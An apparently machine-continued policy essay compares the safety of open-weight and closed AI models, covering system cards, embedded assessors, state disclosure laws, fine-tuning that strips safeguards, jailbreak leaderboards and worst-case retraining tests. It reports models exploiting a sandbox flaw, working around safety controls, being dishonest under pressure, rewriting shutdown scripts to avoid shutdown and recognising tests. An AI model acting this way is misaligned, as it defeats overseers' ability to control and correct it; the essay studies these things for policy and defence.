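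Published weights don't show which dangers the developer tested for, what it found or why it decided to release the model. They don't show what data the model was trained on either. Mozilla, an advocate of openness, examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In the EU, the developer of an exempt model can legally publish it without saying anything about its safety tests. Outsiders can run their own tests, but they have to pay for them and work out which dangers to look for.

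Few users are likely to search a model for a backdoor. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 18% named evaluating or comparing models as a challenge, and 17% complained of insufficient documentation. These are minorities, but searching a model for a backdoor is much harder than comparing models for a product, and developers who never tried it would have had no difficulty to report.

Supporters of openness can reply that a few capable inspectors are enough if they publish what they find. NIST's tests of GLM-5.2 helped people who could never have run them. The AI Office can also examine an open-weight model without waiting for the developer's cooperation, so it has less need for some of the waived documentation. This argument is good for documentation but weaker for safety, because most outside inspectors get the weights no earlier than everyone else, including attackers.

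The argument about small developers supports an exemption based on size and capability more than one based on openness. Some of the best-known open-weight developers, such as Meta and Alibaba, are very large, while a small company that offers a modest model only through an API cannot use the AI Act's open-source exemption. Anthropic cites industry proposals that would avoid this problem by testing the most capable models, whether open or closed, and entirely exempting less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities.

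Lighter paperwork also doesn't have to mean less safety testing. Brooks accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for releasing the model. He considers these duties relatively straightforward. NVIDIA says that openness should come with "rigorous evaluation". Neither demands a worst-case test.

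The AI Act already requires less documentation for open models and imposes stricter duties on frontier models, but it identifies frontier models mainly by the computing power used to train them. A small model trained to imitate a much larger one could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk, but the stricter duties then begin only when the Commission informs the provider, which may be after the weights are public.

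The EU could close part of this gap by making the exemption conditional on a short public record of what the developer tested, including any tests without safeguards. The university in the example might need only a page on one cheap screening test. Larger open developers would have more to do, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests a way for the public to share the cost. The US government would promise to pay developers for frontier open-weight models that met set standards of performance and safety, with payment only on delivery. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars.

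## More disclosure from closed and API-only models

If publishing a model's weights is a form of disclosure, a developer that withholds them should perhaps have to disclose something else. Much of what outsiders know about a closed model comes from its developer, so some researchers and legislators think developers should report more, and give independent assessors more access, when outsiders can inspect less. The EU's AI Act already partly follows this approach by exempting only open models from some of its documentation requirements.

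People who want more disclosure from closed and API-only models worry more that a company will overlook a fault, or have commercial reasons not to disclose one, than that outsiders will tamper with the model.

### What a system card contains

The main public evidence about an API-only model is usually its system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. The two products have the same weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which Anthropic relaxes for the vetted customers who get Mythos. The card covers catastrophic risks, hacking, harmful requests, behavior as an agent, alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends), the model's possible welfare, and general abilities. Anthropic notes which version it used in each evaluation, so readers can distinguish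 the model's underlying abilities from those the public can access.

Some of the results are unflattering. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it was less honest under pressure. During an outside partner's tests, it exploited a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated test environment, to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic also found that when its staff used the model, it worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An outsider with an API account might have noticed the dishonesty, but only Anthropic could have counted the incidents that occurred during its staff's use.

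The card contains much less about training. Anthropic describes the data in one paragraph, as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It names its web crawler but no datasets, and the training section omits the parameter count and the computing power used. Anthropic also ran most of the evaluations itself, although outside testers contributed to its risk assessments and launch decisions.

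OpenAI's cards cover similar ground. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online comparison of 28 cards from nine developers, lists the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words. OpenAI has let outside organisations evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these organisations tested skills such as hacking, planning laboratory work and evading oversight. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage and compared it with pre-release versions, according to its *Scheming research*. Google divides the material differently. In November 2025, it published a fairly short model card for Gemini 3 Pro and put its assessment of severe risks in a separate report.

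*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares these documents and argues that they make models publicly accountable even when the evidence most important to a release decision stays inside the company. A developer may state in a card that it judged a risk to be low without giving readers enough information to work out what result would have changed its mind.

### Testing a model through its answers

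Outside researchers can check some of a card's results through the API, but they learn less than they would from the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains why and distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Access | What the assessor gets | What the assessor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for any input | Examples of good and bad behavior |
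| Grey-box | Some internal numbers as well, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the model came to answering differently |
| White-box | Full use of the weights, including the model's internal activity and further training | Causes of failures, hidden abilities and worst-case behavior |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | How the developer built and tested the model, and where faults are likely |

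Suppose a model writes insecure code only when a request contains a certain three-word sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, so an assessor who tried 1,000 a second would need almost 4,000 years to test them all. An assessor with the weights can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output and use this to guide the search. They can also look for unusual activity inside the model. These methods can still miss the trigger, but they are much better than guessing.

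Black-box tests can also make a model seem safer than it is. A hosted product may combine a model with several filters, and an outsider who receives a refusal often cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter. If a filter blocked a request that the model would have answered, the product's safety depends on that filter, and someone may find a way around it.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues think that assessors can run white-box tests without their own copy of the weights. A developer could give them an interface that never reveals the weights, or have them work on its premises. Legal agreements could add protection.

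For *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) interviewed researchers and examined the access that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three other developers offered. They found that this access varied and was often insufficient. The developers decided who got access, so they could favor research that suited their own priorities or posed little commercial threat.

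Researchers needed stable model versions, because most developers did not make clear when they changed a model or its filters. They also needed deeper access, for example to the base model (the model before its developer trains it to behave as an assistant) and to the filters as separate components. Cost was another barrier, so Harrington and Vermeulen recommended subsidised API use.

Legal protection matters because a good safety test can look exactly like abuse. A researcher who tries to get weapon-making instructions from a chatbot breaks the same terms of service as someone who wants the weapon. Developers could suspend the researcher's account, and few had an adequate appeals process. Harrington and Vermeulen proposed a "safe harbour", a promise by developers not to punish people who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. They also wanted an independent body to run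 a research access programme, so that companies would no longer choose who evaluates their models.

### Models that only staff use

System cards normally appear when a model is released, but a model can cause harm before then, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Other models may never be released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, for coding and other work. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates without intending to release.

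The Partnership on AI therefore recommends that precautions for closed frontier models start before training. It says developers should forecast what a model will be able to do, begin on a smaller scale, test for risks as they proceed and update the forecast. It also expects them to have a process for deciding when not to release a model.

OpenAI has added reviews at two later points, one before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its planned use. The first review can catch problems in models that never reach customers, but it would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke in. Precautions against that kind of accident have to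 cover training and evaluation too.

Anthropic publishes risk reports that are not tied to a particular release. They grew out of a pilot on Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic (2025) commissioned reviews from an internal team and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In February 2026, Anthropic held its first formal review of a model before internal use, spending 24 hours checking the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview.

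Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Model 2 as well as released models. It argues that a misaligned model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic reasons that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and that the misalignment it already knows about should do little harm. It adds that testing would probably have revealed severe misalignment that affected a model's behavior everywhere, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage if a model did try something dangerous. The report also lists ways this reasoning could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and behave better during them.

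A report of this kind can reveal problems that no API user could find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights a disclosure in the August report that most coverage missed. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. API users could not have detected this because the filters on ordinary customers' conversations could have worked perfectly throughout.

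However, the reports lag behind the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the August report described the situation on 15 July, a month before it appeared, and that a month now seems like a long time. He also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

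METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR assessed companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The companies had to approve any non-public facts in the report, but METR disclosed whether anything important to its conclusions was missing.

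Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and report their reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

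In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Delays matter more for a release decision than for a periodic report, because a warning published after launch cannot inform public debate before it.

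### What METR could not publish

METR's work at Anthropic shows that redaction can keep a lot from readers even when the company has no veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to find faults in each one.

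METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied the company's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

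Readers can see how uncertain one part of this estimate is. METR used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks and found that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR said the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

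But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. However, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently if they had been able to see it.

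The assessment also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version reported a substantial speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

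The difference mattered because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, had reported no sustained doubling due to AI. Readers of the public documents could not have known how close the estimate was.

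### Three state laws

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, but three US states have made some disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

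SB 53 requires more of developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This duty is the most relevant to closed models because it applies whether or not a model is released.

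New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

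All three laws base their main duties on the scale of the developer and its models, not on whether the weights are public. SB 53 counts both API access and public download as deployment, though it requires a safety framework to explain how the developer protects unreleased weights. Otherwise, a large developer with an API-only model and one with an open-weight model could have to give California the same report, even though outsiders could check only the open-weight developer's report against the model itself.

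Illinois's audits could partly make up for this, since independent audits are most useful when nobody else can inspect the model. The revenue threshold is a weaker feature because, although it spares small companies the cost of compliance, a company can build a dangerous closed model before it earns $500 million a year.

### Attackers, competitors and dependent assessors

Detailed disclosure can help people misuse a model. For example, a list of prompts that defeated a chatbot's filters would help others defeat them again. Anthropic gave this risk and commercial sensitivity as reasons for redacting its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

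A host can often avoid the problem by repairing a weakness before describing it. It can immediately publish how often an attack succeeded and release the details later, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. Anthropic disclosed that contractors' chats had lacked filters only after the gap had ended. Some material stays dangerous, such as correct answers to test questions about making a pathogen, and a developer has good reason to show it only to vetted assessors. That danger doesn't justify hiding the fact that a test went badly.

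Trade secrets are harder to deal with because information about how a company trains its models may keep its value for years. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report in November. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that the case for not publishing secrets did not rule out showing them to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

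Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic has a real safety reason for secrecy, since helping rivals move faster could increase the risk from all of them, but that reason applies much more to publication than to a confidential reading. A report read in confidence could still leak. METR (2026) describes how it limits that risk by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and restricting details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss them only under code names. A parliamentary committee might need similar precautions, or could ask a technical body such as the UK AI Security Institute to read the report for it.

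SB 53 offers a useful rule for the public version. A developer may redact trade secrets or information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator can check whether the redactions were honest.

Critics also fear that disclosure will become a ritual. Samadi argues in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* that a long system card can "convert open questions into polished categories". Gyges (2026) has the same concern about embedded assessors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that if the independence rules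 for financial auditors applied to METR's staff, METR as a whole would probably have to withdraw over conflicts of interest.

METR's record counters part of this criticism. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the text in response. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) shows that the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's November findings were also inconvenient for Anthropic. METR took no payment for that work, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

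Gyges is right, however, that embedded assessors lack authority. Anthropic's chief executive compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR can criticise a release but cannot stop it, and a company under commercial pressure could replace a demanding assessor with a more agreeable one. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as their access. Repeatable tests would make such a replacement easier to detect, because a second assessor could rerun them and compare the results. Illinois's audits will make having an assessor mandatory, but their value will depend heavily on who chooses the auditor and how much evidence the auditor can see.

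## Do safeguards last after release?

How long safeguards last helps determine how much a developer's duties should change with openness. If safeguards fail about equally at every level of openness, the release channel matters less than the model's capabilities, but it matters a great deal if they hold on the developer's servers and fail only after people download the weights. Tests since 2023 have found failures both on developers' servers and in downloaded models, but these failures differ in how much effort it takes to cause them and whether anyone can repair them.

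When someone downloads a model, the only safeguards that come with it are those in its weights, mainly its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The host's filters, monitoring and account bans do not cover the downloaded copy.

### Safeguards added after training

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, after it has learned most of what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues that helps explain why this protection is weak. Fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities and leaves them intact, so a little more fine-tuning can bring them back.

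Researchers first demonstrated this in 2023 and 2024, on models that are now obsolete. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) cites several of these early results. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The same year, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on apparently harmless examples could also weaken a model's refusals, so a business could damage the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for its customers. Other researchers then designed safeguards to survive tampering, but in 2024 Qi and colleagues found that two of these were brittle.

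O'Brien and colleagues reported in August 2025 that a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer could consistently undo existing safeguard techniques. Each step slightly adjusts the model's weights after it processes a batch of examples. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a few dozen training examples are enough to remove safeguards, and the work takes minutes.

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, measured how much dangerous ability this kind of failure exposes. They compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. They scored each version by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it answered by its accuracy on harmless questions about related science. A model's safety gap is the difference between its two scores.

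Most of the Llama models with their safeguards intact complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% but hardly changed the models' knowledge. Accuracy on harmless questions increased with model size, from about 55% for the model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion.

Suppose both of these models answered 4% of dangerous requests with their safeguards intact and 95% without them. With safeguards, the models would score almost the same, 0.02 and 0.03. Without safeguards, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. A developer that tested only the versions with safeguards would therefore miss most of the danger from the larger model.

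Dombrowski and colleagues found this widening gap in both families, but they caution that two families are too few to establish a general rule. None of the models had safeguards designed to resist tampering. The score is also only a rough proxy, and it would be too high if the models were worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. Removing safeguards can also make a model less useful, but developers can't count on this as a deterrent. One method reduced the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but another did almost no damage.

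### Keeping the knowledge out

Fine-tuning can revive knowledge that a model was trained to withhold, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from learning it. They removed text about dual-use biology from the training data. Their filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list of suspect keywords, and this caught 8.42% of documents in the main training set. The strictest version discarded every flagged document. A milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents from the last phase of training, and kept nearly half of them.

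The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered data and, for comparison, added a strong safeguard after training. This safeguard, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material.

The test used biology questions that are harmless in themselves, but answering them correctly indicates knowledge relevant to weapons. In the harder version, which did not show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance.

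The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking. A safeguard that survives harmless changes is especially useful in an open-weight model, because many honest users will adapt the model.

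O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities, including general knowledge outside biology, common sense and reading comprehension. But their filters also discarded many harmless documents, which they warn could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

Filtering failed as a safeguard when the models were given the missing information during use. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. An AI agent with a search tool could find such material by itself. Circuit breaking complemented filtering by making the models worse at using supplied information, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied information together.

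O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information with a search tool could also read it without the model. This is a fair point about isolated facts, but it is less reassuring if that person needs a model to explain a paper or combine it with others.

Resistance to 10,000 steps is also modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to obtain. The questions and associated datasets for the test they used cost its developers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

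The models were small and deliberately undertrained, so the experiment does not show that filtering works for frontier models, and OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss did not work. Filtering still has the strongest evidence of any safeguard for downloadable weights, at least for scientific knowledge. A developer that relies on it has to test its own model, because a filter that worked on a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not stop a larger one from inferring the knowledge that was removed.

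### How well hosted safeguards hold

Safeguards can fail even when a developer keeps a model's weights private. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that every frontier model remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, though open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The subject of the request could matter even more. For one model, testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributed this thirtyfold difference to companies' investment in protecting a few areas. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

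Timm, Struppek and colleagues compared four hosted models in July 2026 (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They built jailbreaks from publicly known components, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance, and tested them on harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the lower limit on cost for the two strongest models.

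| Hosted model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attempts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

With expert guidance, 77% of attempts produced a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Switching from that service to a downloaded model would therefore have given an attacker little extra help in getting past refusals. Switching from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, however, would have removed a substantial obstacle.

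The two perfect results apply only to the attacks that Timm and colleagues tried. They excluded methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the target, which can be more powerful. The costs they report are based on using FAR.AI's own tools, so these figures are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

Open-weight models can also refuse harmful requests well if nobody alters them. In *aiXamine* (2026), four open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored between 98.7 and 99.5 out of 100 on standard jailbreak tests. Claude 4.5, the highest-scoring API-only model, scored 98.5, and Gemini 3 scored 70.4. But in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests models acting as agents, direct attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 70% of the time, and the model was substantially weaker than every proprietary model tested. These results are compatible because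 the tasks differed. They suggest that an unmodified model's refusals depend more on the developer's safety work than on whether its weights are open. They don't show how long those refusals would survive fine-tuning.

The larger difference between hosted and downloaded models is what their developers can do after a failure. FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its testers fully bypassed the real-time safeguards on an OpenAI model in 2025, and that OpenAI mitigated the flaw before deployment. A host can also fix a flaw after release or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but a publisher of weights cannot fix an attacker's copy.

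Hosts can repair only the flaws they know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. A host can also overlook a gap in its own systems for months, as Anthropic did when filters were missing from its contractors' chats.

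Some hosts may not fix known flaws. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (*Security Stress Test*, 2026) tested an earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official API. The model blocked every direct harmful request, but their attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time. One was a jailbreak already published for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. DeepSeek could have blocked it on its own servers, but not on the copies of V4 Pro that people had already downloaded.

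### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tests the same model with and without additional guardrails. This avoids a problem with comparisons between companies, which can't isolate the effect of hosting because one company may have trained its model better. DeepSeek released this version on 13 August. It paid for the assessment, but Concordia AI agreed the fee in advance, designed and ran the tests itself, and did not let DeepSeek review or veto the findings.

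According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the 84-page assessment contains 36 evaluations, of which 16 test capabilities, 13 test behavior and 7 test resistance to attack. They cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, two other Chinese open-weight models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's API-only GPT-5.6 Sol.

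Concordia AI's summary confirms reports that the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. These figures concern loss of control, not compliance with requests for weapons or cyberattacks. Concordia AI describes the guardrails only as "additional" and does not attribute them to DeepSeek, so the 12% may not exactly describe DeepSeek's own service.

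The model often recognised that it was being tested, including in the shutdown evaluation, so Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the results. The true rates could be higher or lower than 40% and 12%.

The results on misuse are more relevant to whether safeguards last. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In the area where they helped least, they apparently recovered less than half of the points lost to the attack. Guardrails can therefore make the same model much more resistant to misuse and still leave it vulnerable.

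Concordia AI ran these tests through an API and did not retrain the model. The results without guardrails describe a downloaded copy run unchanged, with its built-in refusals intact. Someone with the weights could also weaken those refusals, so the 40- to 65-point fall is not a worst-case estimate.

V4 Pro was much safer than the April version, but Concordia AI warned that the improvement depends on safeguards that skilled attackers can get around (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*). Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas, which limits the harm it could cause if the safeguards fail. A more capable model with equally fragile safeguards would be a greater concern.

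A company that runs V4 Pro on its own machines should install its own filters as guardrails. They are trivial to disable, but an honest company won't want to, and they can protect its customers from accidents and unsophisticated misuse. The company should also repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning because, as Tse and colleagues warn, even benign fine-tuning can erode a model's safeguards.

### The value of a claim made before release

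A developer's claim that its closed model has strong safeguards holds only while the weights remain secure and the safeguards cover everyone with access. Outsiders can rarely check either condition. If someone steals the weights, the model's refusals become as easy to remove as those of any downloadable model. Filtering the training data can therefore be worthwhile even for a developer that never intends to release the weights.

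For an API-only model, a claim that safeguards work applies to the date of testing, and the developer can test again later. The claim's value depends on which attacks the testers tried and how quickly the developer fixes failures. A good result does not necessarily hold for the next version. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal biological jailbreaks that expert-guided attacks had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other area.

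If customers can fine-tune a model through the API, a claim about the original model doesn't cover their versions, so the host should test its output filter separately from the model's refusals.

Once a model's weights can be downloaded, a claim about what it refuses mainly describes how it will behave for people who don't modify it. That is useful to a hospital choosing a model, but it is almost no evidence that a determined attacker will fail. A gated download limits who can tamper with the model at first, but it doesn't make the safeguards harder to remove.

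A claim that the model never learned something dangerous can remain more useful after release if the developer tried hard to teach it the missing knowledge and also tested it with that knowledge supplied. Even then, the result applies only to the attacks and amount of training that the developer tried. O'Brien and colleagues found that frontier developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Outsiders can examine the training data and code of a fully open model, but its safeguards are no harder to remove.

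## How much have open-weight releases added to risk?

Once someone strips the safeguards from a downloaded model, the danger depends on what the model can do, and the added risk depends on how much of that other models already made possible. OpenAI tried to measure both before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab did the same for Inkling in July 2026. Both concluded that their releases would add little risk. Government institutes and research groups have also measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed-weight ones, which helps in judging such conclusions.

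### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the risk of misuse from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead simulated an attacker by retraining gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as dangerous as they could make it.

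OpenAI assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Its researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI thought this extra training might bring the model to "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

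Wallace and colleagues compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2) and with o3, an API-only model that OpenAI had already judged below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, and they also had scores from human experts.

| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
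| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th percentile) | Above |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

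Before the retraining, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. The retrained model scored below o3 on nearly all the biology tests. On the multiple-choice questions, a near-final version scored one point higher than o3, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows o3 ahead of the release version. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1-0528.

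Retraining achieved much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but it still scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level ones. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

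An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone privately searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

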